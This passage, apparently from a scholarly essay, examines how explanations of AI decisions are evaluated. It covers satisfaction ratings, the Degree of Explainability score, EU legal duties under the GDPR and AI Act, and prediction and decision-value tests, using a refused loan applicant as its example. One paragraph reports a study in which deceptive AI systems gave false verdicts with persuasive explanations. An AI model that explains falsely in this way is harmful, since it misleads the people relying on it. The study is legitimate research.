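A 2008 study by Deena Weisberg, Keil and three colleagues comes closer to Mary's survey, because its participants rated how satisfying they found explanations they had just read. Each participant read about a psychological finding, such as the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two items that appear in quick succession. According to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the finding. Half of each kind also contained information about the brain that was irrelevant to the explanation.

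For example, a bad explanation might say that people miss the second item because they have trouble noticing it. The version with neuroscience might add that scans show activity in the frontal lobes, and that this is why people have trouble noticing the second item. The addition tells the reader where something happens in the brain, but the explanation is still circular.

The review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 people with no training in the field, but had no effect on good ones. Students in an introductory neuroscience course showed the same pattern. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins later found that neither the extra length nor the jargon accounted for the effect. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that experts, by contrast, thought the irrelevant information made good explanations worse.

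Satisfaction partly reflected the quality of the explanation. When people compared a good explanation directly with a bad one, they generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

Other researchers have questioned how strong the effect is. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate it and a related effect of brain images had largely failed. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little support for the claim that brain images are unusually persuasive. Their criticism matters less for explanations in words, where Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins replicated the effect.

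Scurich and Shniderman proposed that people credit neuroscience selectively. They gave participants a newspaper article about a brain study and varied the study's result. Participants judged the study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised an otherwise identical study when it did not. This fits Grimm's view that the feeling of understanding depends on background beliefs. But it makes satisfaction look even less useful as a test of understanding, because two people with opposite beliefs would approve of opposite explanations.

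Neuroscience is one of several features that make explanations more appealing. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists others, including greater length, more causes, and an empty label for what needs explaining. A bank could therefore raise its survey scores by giving Mary an empty label such as "credit profile insufficiency".

These results are a problem for a theory that makes the feeling part of the definition of explanation. Trout quotes one from the psychologist William Brewer and colleagues, who say that in everyday use an explanation provides a conceptual framework "that leads to a feeling of understanding in the reader-hearer". If the feeling were enough, a circular account could become an explanation when someone added a sentence about the frontal lobes. Brewer and colleagues could reply that a circular account provides no framework, but then they would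 be excluding it for lacking a framework, not for failing to produce the feeling.

Most of the explainee-centred theories in earlier sections avoid this problem. Achinstein would consider the circular account too empty to count as an answer, and it would not help anyone draw the inferences that Nyrup and Robinson look for or make the better decisions that Harding and colleagues measure. Michael Scriven, one of Hempel's early critics, had already allowed for such theories in 1962. De Regt and colleagues report that Scriven thought an explanation must be able to produce understanding, and that understanding, like knowledge, is not a matter of one's own opinion, since examiners test both.

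The experiments don't undermine Hempel and Oppenheim's view either, because it treats the feeling of familiarity as neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation. But the experiments also don't favor that view over Achinstein's or Scriven's, because showing that people are poor judges of whether they have understood leaves open whether an explanation has to produce understanding.

### Explanations from AI systems

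AI researchers soon found similar effects. Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested a prototype app that recommended meals. They divided 30 people into three groups, who received a real explanation of the recommendations, an empty one that conveyed no information, or none. The empty explanations appeared to produce about as much trust as the real ones. With around ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it is better evidence that empty explanations can produce trust than that they produce as much as real ones.

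Buçinca and colleagues (2020) compared ratings with performance in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Participants judged the fat content of meals with help from an AI system that explained its suggestions. People's trust in a system and preference for it did not predict how well they did when they used it. Results from an easier substitute task, in which people used the explanations to guess what the AI would say, did not predict this either. Replacing ratings with a test of inferences may therefore also mislead, because someone who can predict a system's answers may still not know when to overrule it.

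Language models make the problem more pressing because they can explain almost any answer fluently. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, based on its internal probabilities. If a model gives its answer a 60 per cent chance of being right and a reader of its explanation puts the chance at 80 per cent, the gap is 20 percentage points. Steyvers and colleagues also compared how well people's confidence and models' confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

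Longer explanations made people more confident even when they did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. People's confidence became a better guide to which answers were right because the explanations now contained information about that. So a reader's reaction can track the truth if the explanation's wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right, although the reader may not be able to tell whether it does.

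A dishonest explainer can exploit the same reaction. Danry and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, showed 1,192 people news headlines along with an AI system's verdict on whether each was true. Some systems gave false verdicts with explanations to support them. These explanations were more persuasive than honest ones and increased belief in false headlines more than a false verdict alone did. People found an explanation less credible when its reasoning was logically invalid, so they did respond to one real virtue of explanations. But a valid argument from false premises can still mislead, and readers who don't know the facts cannot detect this by examining the logic.

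On Faye's theory, the deceptive explanations had more explanatory force than the honest ones, while Hempel and Oppenheim would say that the deceptive ones explained nothing. The experiment cannot settle which use of "explanation" is right, but it shows that someone who measures only persuasion may recommend the deceptive system.

Researchers still rely heavily on ratings. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they spot fake online reviews. The interviewees looked for cues such as a coherent story, details of real experience and plausible emotion. The researchers then instructed a language model to refer to these cues when it explained why a classifier had marked a review as fake. They had 166 participants rate these explanations and those from a standard method, which highlights influential words,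 on six qualities, including understandability, satisfaction, trust and support for decisions. The language model's explanations had distinct advantages.

These ratings are useful for finding out what people can read comfortably. They do not show that the participants became better at spotting fake reviews, or that the classifier used emotion or coherence. An explanation built from people's own ideas about fake reviews is likely to agree with what they already believe, and Scurich and Shniderman's participants favoured explanations that did so. Naveed and colleagues recognise part of this risk, warning that fluent explanations can persuade people too much without helping them understand.

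Easy access to AI may also affect how people judge their own understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may think they know something if they can quickly look it up with a search engine or an AI system, and may mistake a shallow answer from a trusted source for a deep one. It predicts that such illusions will grow as outside information becomes easier to reach. If so, a customer who can ask a chatbot about her refusal at any time may report that she understands it before she has asked.

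### Only Mary knows what she wanted to know

Mary has an advantage over any researcher who tests her because she knows what she was trying to find out. The researcher has to decide which inferences matter, and may choose the wrong ones. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of a person trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which buttons to press. They would fail a test on short-range radio waves, even though they had received the explanation they asked for.

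Some of the apparent overconfidence in the illusion of explanatory depth may arise because participants and experimenters interpret the question differently. People who rate their understanding of a can opener highly may be thinking of how to use one, and they give lower ratings when asked explicitly about the mechanism.

People know what they wanted to find out, which is a good reason to ask them what it was and whether an explanation dealt with it. But knowing the question doesn't mean knowing the answer. The wife in Faye's example knows what she is asking about the lipstick on her husband's collar, but this doesn't help her find out whether his story about the bus is true. On van Fraassen's division of labour, Mary can say that she wanted to know how to get a loan, but whether waiting will get her one depends on her file and the network.

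Mary's dissatisfaction may therefore be more informative than her satisfaction. If she says that the page left out how to avoid another inquiry, the bank can check the page and see that she is right. If she says that it included everything she needed, she may have overlooked the percentage that will not improve with time. Complaints can also mislead, since some customers will give the page a low rating only because the bank refused them. Asking customers what was missing would help separate these cases, which a score out of five does not do.

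Even the explainee's authority over which question to answer has limits, because she may know too little to ask the one that matters most to her. She could be entirely satisfied with an answer to the only question she thought of.

People might be able to learn to judge their own understanding better. Trout mentions an experiment in which a demanding programme of feedback removed overconfidence, though he doubts that anyone receives such training in ordinary life. Ylikoski thinks explaining things more often and more explicitly might help, but he notes that researchers have found it hard to improve people's judgements of how well they have understood a text. Asking Mary to explain the refusal in her own words before she fills in the survey would take little effort. The Rozenblit and Keil experiments suggest that this would make her answer more cautious, but it would not tell her whether her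 explanation was correct.

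## Scoring information without an explainee: the Degree of Explainability and what the law requires

The bank can test whether Mary understands the page only after showing it to her. Sovrano and Vitali want engineers and regulators to be able to judge the information earlier, without testing it on anyone. Their Degree of Explainability (DoX) is a score that software calculates from a text, based on the idea that a text has more potential to explain something if it can answer more basic questions about it. With the same settings, the software always gives the same text the same score, whatever AI system the text describes. Sovrano and Vitali hope the score will expose poor information even when the people who receive it are satisfied.

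### From a text to a number

Somebody first has to choose the aspects of the subject that need explaining. For heart disease, these might be "heart", "stroke", "vessel", "disease", "angina" and "symptom". The software combines each aspect with a fixed set of basic questions, which Sovrano and Vitali call archetypes, to produce "archetypal questions" such as "What is angina?" and "Why a stroke?"

The archetypes come from linguistics. Eight are single words: what, who, how, where, when, which, whose and why. Some linguists use such questions to represent the meaning of a sentence, such as who did what to whom. Another seventeen are longer, such as "what is the reason", "what is an example" and "unless what". These correspond to the ways one part of a text can relate to another. For example, "what is the reason" corresponds to "because".

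The software then works through the text in four steps:

1. It splits the text into short clauses, called details, and finds the ones about each aspect.
2. It gives each detail a pertinence score, normally between 0 and 1, for each question. To do this, a language model converts the question and the detail into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The model reads the detail together with the sentence or paragraph it came from.
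3. It discards any detail that nearly repeats a more pertinent one.
4. It ignores details whose pertinence falls below a threshold and adds up the scores of the rest.

In symbols, let D<sub>a</sub> be the details about aspect a, let p(d, q<sub>a</sub>) be the pertinence of detail d to question q about that aspect, and let t be the threshold. The total for one question about one aspect is:

P(a, q) = Σ p(d, q<sub>a</sub>), counting only the details d in D<sub>a</sub> for which p(d, q<sub>a</sub>) ≥ t

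The software averages these totals over the set of aspects, A:

R(q) = Σ<sub>a</sub> P(a, q) / |A|

Strictly, DoX is the whole list of these averages, one for each archetype. Lists are hard to rank, so Sovrano and Vitali usually compare texts by their average DoX over the set of archetypes, Q:

Average DoX = Σ<sub>q</sub> R(q) / |Q|

They work through an example with invented pertinence scores. The text is one sentence, which states that aspirin treats pain and reduces inflammation because it inhibits the production of prostaglandins, chemicals that the body makes. The four aspects are aspirin, pain, inflammation and prostaglandins, and to keep things short they use only "why" and "how". After the software removes duplicates, these details are left:

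| Aspect | Detail | Pertinence to "why" | Pertinence to "how" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | Aspirin treats pain and inflammation | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Aspirin | Aspirin limits prostaglandin production | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pain | Aspirin treats pain | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Inflammation | Aspirin reduces inflammation | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Prostaglandins | Aspirin limits prostaglandin production | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A threshold of 0.5 excludes the details about pain and inflammation. For "why", aspirin gets 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and prostaglandins get 0.6, for a total of 2.0. Dividing by the four aspects gives 0.5. For "how", aspirin gets 1.4 and prostaglandins get 0.8, for a total of 2.2, or 0.55 after dividing by four. The average DoX across the two questions is 0.525.

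The settings strongly affect the score. The sentence contains information about pain but scores nothing for that aspect. With a threshold of 0.15, which Sovrano and Vitali found suitable for their two test systems, every detail would count and the average would be 0.7. If the software had kept the threshold at 0.5 but failed to remove two near-duplicates about aspirin, the average would have been 0.825, although the sentence would be no more informative.

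### Ten weak remarks against one good answer

Because the software adds up pertinence scores, extra text can easily raise the total and will hardly ever lower it. Suppose one version of Mary's page has a single line that says what a credit inquiry is, which scores 0.9 for the question "What is an inquiry?" Another version has ten different remarks that mention inquiries without saying what they are, and each scores 0.2. With the threshold at 0.15, all ten remarks count and add up to 2.0, so the second version scores more than twice as high even though it doesn't answer the question.

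Sovrano and Vitali used a sum rather than an average because they wanted to compare small collections of information with large ones. With an average, one good sentence could score as highly as a whole library. They acknowledge that using a sum prevents them from putting the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, since nobody knows in advance how many details a text might contain. Counting only the most pertinent detail for each question would keep the score between 0 and 1 and make padding useless, but it would no longer reward a text for going into depth.

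The score also does not measure whether the information is true. If someone changed the aspirin sentence to say that the drug *increases* the production of prostaglandins, it would still be on topic, and a language model would probably rate it as nearly as pertinent as before. The abstract of the DoX paper describes explainability as proportional to the number of relevant questions that information can "correctly answer", but nothing in the formula checks whether an answer is correct. Sovrano and Vitali say that DoX assumes the information is true, and that people should always use it alongside a measure of correctness. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that has already checked its documents, but it would be less reassuring to a regulator who suspects that the documents are wrong.

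### Taking the explanation tool away

Sovrano and Vitali first tested DoX by removing explanations from two systems and seeing whether the score fell. One was the loan system that refused Mary. The other predicts a patient's risk of heart disease for telephone help desk staff, who are not doctors and have to decide whether a caller should speak to one. A tool called TreeSHAP shows them how much each of the patient's measurements raised or lowered the predicted risk.

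They calculated the average DoX of each system's page with and without the output of its explanation tool. They did this with two language models to see whether the choice of model affected the result.

| System | Language model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | MiniLM | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Loan | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Heart disease | MiniLM | 0.34 | 0.79 |
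| Heart disease | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.24 | 0.61 |

Sovrano and Vitali reported different figures in earlier work, and they attribute the change to improvements in their software, which now avoids counting duplicate details. A DoX of 0.8 therefore means little unless the reader knows which version of the software and which language model produced it.

The rise was almost guaranteed, because the aspects Sovrano and Vitali chose for the loan system included the factors that would change the result and their relative importance, which the tool's output describes. The loan page covered 43 per cent of the aspects and the heart page 48 per cent without that output, and both covered all of them with it. Sovrano and Vitali themselves call a comparison with an unexplained system "exceptional and naive".

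The scores for individual questions suggest that the models were largely measuring whether a detail and a question concern the same topic. The developers of the loan system's tool designed it to answer why an input belongs in a particular class, yet with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the loan page scores 0.67 for "when" and only 0.41 for "why". With MiniLM it scores 0.84 for "why", but also 0.80 for "who" and 0.78 for "where". It is hard to see how a page about Mary's three shortfalls could answer "where" almost as well as "why". MiniLM did better when Sovrano and Vitali scored a single sentence about what happens in the heart during angina, giving it 0.57 for "why" and nothing for "who" or "when".

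### Two quizzes

A better test is whether people learn more from information with a higher DoX. Sovrano and Vitali used two user studies with 192 participants in total. The studies measured "effectiveness" by the number of correct answers in a multiple-choice quiz.

In the loan study, they recruited 103 people from the United Kingdom, the United States and Ireland through an online platform. They randomly assigned 51 to a page like Mary's. The other 52 had the same page but could click on words in it to open overviews, which the software compiled from 58 web pages, mostly from a consumer website about credit scores. Everyone then took a seven-question quiz. The basic page answered two of the questions, such as what the system had decided about Mary's application. On the other five, such as what an inquiry is, people with the overviews did better (p = 0.007). If the overviews had no effect,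 a difference at least this large would occur about seven times in a thousand.

The heart study involved 89 students at an Italian university, with about 20 people for each of four versions. One version was the basic page, which answered three of the quiz's eighteen questions. The other three versions added the same material from 103 web pages but presented it differently. On the fifteen questions that the basic page could not answer, all three did better than it did:

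| Version | How people used it | p-value against the basic page |
|---|---|---|
| Long document | They read a static text of more than 50 pages with a linked table of contents | 0.003 |
| How-why explainer | They clicked on words to open overviews that answered "how" and "why" | 0.02 |
| YAI4Hu | They opened overviews that answered more kinds of question, and could type questions of their own | 0.0002 |

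Sovrano and Vitali then recalculated DoX using aspects taken from the quiz questions. With MiniLM, the average rose from 0.5 for the basic loan page to 7.45 for the page with the overviews, and from 0.17 for the basic heart page to 8.65 for the other versions. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, it rose from 0.22 to 6.41 for the loan pages and from 0.09 to 9.03 for the heart pages. They conclude that increasing DoX increases effectiveness.

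The studies show that people can find and use extra information, but they provide weak evidence for the score. The comparisons left out every question that the basic page could answer, because Sovrano and Vitali predicted an improvement only on tasks that the extra information covered. But people who had to guess what LDL is were always likely to do worse than people who could look it up. The basic pages also contained about a hundredth as much information as the other versions, so a word count would also have predicted which versions did better. An experiment would need to compare texts of similar length but different scores to show that DoX adds something to a word count.

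The score and the quiz were not independent either, because the quiz determined the aspects. Many of the quiz questions had little to do with the AI system. One asked for the most common type of heart disease in the United States, and another asked what a thallium stress test is. Someone could answer both without knowing why the system put a particular patient at medium risk. The comparison left out the question of what drove that patient's risk, because the basic page already showed the most important factors.

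Sovrano and Vitali also tested whether DoX correlated with effectiveness across the versions. The correlation was moderate (0.62) but not statistically significant (p = 0.38). A correlation of that size gives that p-value when there are only four pairs of scores, which is far too few to show whether DoX and effectiveness rise together. Elsewhere in the paper, they nevertheless write that their experiments "clearly and undoubtedly" confirm the hypothesis.

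### One score for a document and an interactive tool

The long document, the how-why explainer and YAI4Hu all have the same DoX because the software scores only the material, not how people reach it. Sovrano and Vitali report that people found the interactive versions more usable than the static one. On the fifteen questions, though, the long document had a clearer advantage over the basic page than the how-why explainer did. This may be because answers were harder to reach in the how-why explainer. People using the long document could reach any answer in one step. With the how-why explainer, four answers took at least three steps, and people could not reach the answer about tests for cholesterol at all, even though it was in the material.

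Sovrano and Vitali see the identical scores as an advantage because they let engineers judge the information separately from its presentation. If the material contains nothing about inquiries, redesigning the page will not help Mary. This is the strongest argument for the score, and it fits their distinction between explainable information and explanation.

It fits less well with their claim that DoX measures illocution, by which they mean answering questions the user has not asked. In an earlier experiment with more than 60 people, Sovrano and Vitali compared a static explainer with interactive versions of it. They said the versions differed in "illocutionary power" because some answered more unasked questions, and found that greater illocutionary power could make explanations significantly more effective. If versions made from the same material can differ in illocutionary power, a score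 that is the same for all of them does not measure that power.

Achinstein's theory differs from DoX in requiring a speaker's intention, which a collection of web pages does not have. Under his theory, a person can also explain why the trains are late by answering a single question. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that they "depart from Achinstein's definition" and note that he deliberately offered no list of question types and no measure of how pertinent an answer is, because what makes something understandable depends on the interests and knowledge of the person asking. DoX provides both. It is more accurately described as an estimate of how much relevant material a text offers to someone who wants to explain.

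Even this estimate depends on people's needs, because somebody has to choose the aspects. An engineer who lists "risk" and "result" will get a different score for Mary's page from one who also lists "inquiry". Sovrano and Vitali recognise that choosing aspects is difficult and that some questions matter more than others, and they mention research suggesting that users of AI systems care most about "why". They still give every question the same weight because they think any other choice would be somewhat subjective. But equal weighting is also a choice, and it treats "Whose inquiry?" and "How do I avoid an inquiry?" as equally important to Mary.

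Sovrano and Vitali's practical advice is more modest than their main hypothesis. They say DoX cannot completely replace user studies but recommend it as a cheap early test, since a system with a low score is unlikely to do well with users later. For this purpose, the scores for individual aspects are more useful than the average. In the aspirin example, the average is 0.525, but one aspect scored 1.4 and two scored zero. The bank could see from a score of zero for "inquiry" what to add, although a high score would not show that it had explained that aspect well.

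### Matching measures to kinds of speech act

Sovrano and Vitali sort measures of explanation by the speech act each assumes. They match each measure to the closest philosophical theory, based on the measure's purpose and how it works, then ask whether that theory treats explaining as a locutionary, illocutionary or perlocutionary act. They also suggest which kind of act is enough in different settings.

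| Speech act | Examples of measures | Where this act is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Locutionary: saying something | How many rules an explanation contains, how stable it is, how well it matches the model | Most work on explainable AI |
| Illocutionary: aiming to produce understanding | DoX | Law |
| Perlocutionary: having an effect on the hearer | Satisfaction, trust, curiosity, success at a task | Education |

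They argue that a classroom explanation is valid only if it works for the person who receives it, so a teacher can't explain general relativity to a three-year-old as she would to a physics student. In explainable AI, by contrast, an explanation only has to reveal something about the black box.

The table helps readers notice when two measures are about different things. TreeSHAP, for example, has a sound mathematical basis, but people using the page that relied on it still did poorly in the heart quiz. However, Sovrano and Vitali also hold that perlocutionary measures depend on subjective opinions or outcomes, which conflates two things they separate in their DoX paper. Satisfaction is an opinion, but a quiz answer is right or wrong whatever the person thinks of the page, and they call quiz scores objective in that paper for this reason. So the subjectivity of ratings is no reason to avoid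 testing people.

### Whether the law needs only the information

Sovrano and Vitali say that a legal explanation must contain the necessary information in ordinary, easily understood language, but need not be tailored to an individual. They cite legal scholars for the view that an explanation's acceptability in law depends mainly on the depth and breadth of its information. If that is right, a regulator could judge an explanation without finding out whether anyone understood it, and DoX would be a natural tool for this.

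Sovrano and Vitali suggest taking the aspects from legal requirements. One analysis of the law lists four items for consumers: the main features behind a decision, all the features the system processes, the decision itself and the logic of the model. The names of the features could serve as aspects. But Sovrano and Vitali leave open what score should count as compliance, and no European law sets one.

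The approach suits some rules quite well. The European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation requires online marketplaces to tell business sellers which main parameters determine product rankings and why those parameters matter more than others. *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (2023) uses DoX to study how well platforms comply. Here the law specifies the topics, a marketplace publishes one text for many sellers, and an assessor may have a lot of documentation to read. A score could show which topics the text neglects, but not whether the stated parameters really determine the ranking.

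Decisions about individuals are a harder test. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights over how organisations use their data. If an organisation makes a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide such information without being asked. Mary's loan is in dollars, so European law may not apply to her. But suppose a bank in the European Union used the same system and no employee reviewed its decisions.

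The GDPR also regulates how the bank communicates. Article 12 requires information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language, "in particular for any information addressed specifically to a child". This weakens Sovrano and Vitali's claim that legal explanations do not necessarily need to be personalised for a child. They are right that an organisation need not write a separate letter for every reader, but it must consider who its readers are, because children may not understand a text that is plain enough for adults.

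### A formula is not enough

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted these provisions in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and the dispute led a court in Vienna to ask the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

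The Court ruled that the customer could require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result. It held that a company does not meet this duty merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the automated decision in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court linked the duty to a person's right to contest an automated decision, which is hard to use without understanding how the decision was made.

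This is a serious problem for using DoX to test compliance with the GDPR. Suppose the bank described every step of Mary's refusal in grammatical English. The description would run to thousands of pages and could have a very high DoX because it contained so many details about her risk and the factors behind it. The Court's ruling implies that it would still not comply, while a short letter with a far lower score might. Depth and breadth of information are therefore not enough, and too much of either can make an explanation legally worse.

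The words "actually applied" also matter, because a clear and wide-ranging account of criteria the bank did not use would not meet the duty, although it might get a high DoX. Sovrano and Vitali could reply that they always meant people to check correctness separately. But the legal standard still includes truth and concision as well as the ability to answer many questions.

They are right that the ruling does not make the company's duty depend on whether the individual customer understood the decision. If a bank sends a plain and accurate letter and one applicant misreads it, it would be odd to say the bank had broken the law for that reason alone. So the law does not adopt a strictly perlocutionary standard, under which nothing counts as an explanation unless the particular recipient understands it.

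The legal standard does not match Achinstein's either, because a company could sincerely intend a formula to produce understanding and still fail to meet the standard. It is closer to the definitions proposed by Bohlender, Köhl and other engineers, which require that an explanation be able to make a representative member of its target group understand. Data protection authorities interpret "intelligible" similarly in their guidelines on transparency, which say that an average member of the intended audience should understand the information.

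The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile, telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result might be sufficiently transparent and intelligible. The tool's three values come close to this, since they tell Mary what her file would have needed for the outcome to change. But Mary's page would still have to be intelligible to its intended readers. If most refused applicants do not know what an inquiry is, the bank would be wise to add a definition.

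The Court held that a company cannot withhold the information simply by claiming that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The company must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see.

### The bank's rights and Mary's under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with explanation in two places, each concerning a different recipient. Article 13 sets out what the supplier of a "high-risk" AI system owes the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are generally on the high-risk list. The supplier must make the system transparent enough for a deployer such as a bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions that are "concise,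 complete, correct and clear" as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers.

DoX could help with completeness, because Article 13 lists many of the topics that the instructions must cover, such as the system's accuracy and its limitations. It would not help with correctness, and it would tend to reward a supplier for ignoring concision. The law also requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, which one could check more directly by giving some loan officers the instructions and a few difficult cases.

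Sovrano and colleagues studied an early draft of the Act from 2021 and argued that any measure of explainability should meet four conditions. It should help people assess risks, work for all kinds of AI system, adapt to the goals of different explainees, and give accessible results that others can reproduce. They thought it would be hard for measures based on human subjects to meet the last condition, because such measures are expensive and hard to repeat. That is a fair concern, particularly for small companies, but a cheap and repeatable measure is of limited use to a regulator if it does not measure what the law requires.

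Article 86 lets people in Mary's position ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the bank bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the right in the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer had looked at the rating before refusing her. It applies only where other European law does not already provide the same right.

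Under the Act's original timetable, both articles were to apply to credit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit systems. It did not propose postponing Article 86. The consolidated text of the Act gives the current dates for both articles. The GDPR duties do not depend on this timetable.

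Article 86 does not specify who must find an explanation meaningful, but it gives the affected person the right to one, so an explanation that only the bank's engineers could follow would hardly meet the requirement. An official could read the bank's letter and count the elements of the decision it mentions, and software might do this faster. But to judge whether refused applicants can understand the letter, the official would have to guess what they know or ask some of them to use it.

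## Testing an explanation of an AI system by what people can do with it

An official who wants to test the bank's letter on refused applicants has to choose a task for them and decide what counts as doing it well. Researchers who evaluate explanations of AI systems face the same choice. Satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to what people have understood, and a score such as DoX doesn't involve people at all. Most of the alternatives measure either faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, or usefulness, which is how much the explanation helps someone do a task.

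### Accurate but useless, and useful but inaccurate

Engineers can check faithfulness without an explainee. Mary's page implies that the network would have approved her if all three of her values had reached the required level. Engineers can check this by changing the values in her file and running the network again. The result doesn't depend on who reads the page, so it cannot show that the page helps the mortgage broker but not Mary.

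In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) describe two imaginary people who receive explanations that fail in opposite ways. Margaret, who is 72, uses an app to manage her medication. It flags something for her to discuss with her doctor, and she asks what she said to cause concern. The app lists fatigue on five of the last seven days, an average blood pressure of 142/91 and a medication adherence score of 61 per cent. The list is accurate but confuses her, and she doesn't mention it at her next appointment.

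David tells a travel assistant that he will be travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. The assistant recommends a destination, and when he asks why, it cites those two remarks. David is happy with the answer, but he can't tell whether the remarks affected the recommendation or the assistant put together a justification afterwards. A tester could find out by deleting the remark about the child and running the conversation again several times. If the recommendation stays the same, that remark made no difference, at least while the remark about the outdoors was still there, so the tester should also try deleting both.

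People can benefit even from an explanation that is certain to be unfaithful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from an AI system. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the system raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (confidence interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, so the real highlights may not have helped more. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or rely more on the system's verdict.

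Guo and colleagues hold that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. This is plausible for a person trying to understand hotel reviews, but much less so for an auditor trying to understand the model, because random highlights would give the auditor false beliefs about it.

### Predicting what the model will do

One way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its output. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two versions of this test in 2017. In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, and predict how a change to the input would affect the output. The tester can check either kind of answer by running the model.

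The bank could ask Mary one question of each kind:

- **Forward.** Another applicant's accounts have an average age of 85 months, and 95 per cent of them were never delinquent. Her last credit inquiry was this month. How will the network rate her?
- **Counterfactual.** Mary waits seven months without opening or closing an account or applying for credit. How will the network rate her then?

Mary's page is enough to answer the counterfactual question. Seven months is long enough to correct two of her values, but waiting does not raise her percentage never delinquent, so she should expect another refusal.

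The page helps Mary much less with the forward question and may even mislead her. It lists changes to her own file that would change the network's output, so it doesn't imply that everyone with a recent inquiry gets a refusal. The other applicant's older accounts might make up for the inquiry. If Mary treats the three values as general rules, she will predict a refusal with more confidence than the page justifies.

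A score on either test means little without a comparison. If the network approves 80 of the 100 applicants in the test, someone who always predicts approval will get 80 per cent right without understanding the network. The tester therefore needs a second group who answer the same questions without the explanation. The most informative cases are those where the model does something people would not expect, because anyone can guess that a model will rate "I loved this book" as a positive review.

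Naveed and colleagues collected ratings of explanations for a fake-review detector. They argue that highlighted words often reflect statistical correlations the detector learned, because fake and genuine reviews use similar vocabulary, and that these words mean little to ordinary readers. They could have tested whether the highlights or the language model's explanations taught participants more about the detector by asking them to predict its verdict on new reviews. Asking participants which of the new reviews were fake would test a different ability, since a person might learn to predict the detector's mistakes without learning to avoid them. In the study of meals by Buçinca and colleagues, success at predicting an AI system's answers was a poor guide to how well people used the system.

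### What an explanation is worth to a decision

Guo and colleagues, like Harding and colleagues, value an explanation by how much it improves people's decisions. An evaluator has to specify the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, the prior probability p(s) of each state s, and the payoff u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 if the doctor orders one and the patient has the disease, 0 if the doctor orders one and the patient doesn't have the disease, and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 if the doctor doesn't order one.

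Someone who knows nothing about the individual case can do no better than choose the action with the highest average payoff:

R<sub>∅</sub> = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> p(s) u(a, s)

Someone who receives a signal v, such as a test result or an explanation, can choose the best action for each signal:

R<sub>V</sub> = Σ<sub>v</sub> p(v) max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> p(s | v) u(a, s)

The value of the information is the difference, R<sub>V</sub> − R<sub>∅</sub>.

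The same payoffs apply to the bank's customers. Suppose each refused customer can either apply again in seven months or borrow elsewhere on worse terms. Applying again has a payoff of 1 if the bank approves the loan and 0 if it refuses. Borrowing elsewhere has a payoff of 0.5. Waiting will be enough for 40 per cent of these customers, because time will correct everything that counted against them, but it will not be enough for the other 60 per cent.

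A customer who knows only these proportions would average 0.4 by applying again, so should borrow elsewhere for 0.5. Suppose the bank sends every customer a page like Mary's. Customers who know as much about lending as the broker can tell from the page whether time will solve their problem. They apply again if it will and borrow elsewhere if it won't, for an average of (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7. Customers who know as little as Mary can't tell, so they still borrow elsewhere.

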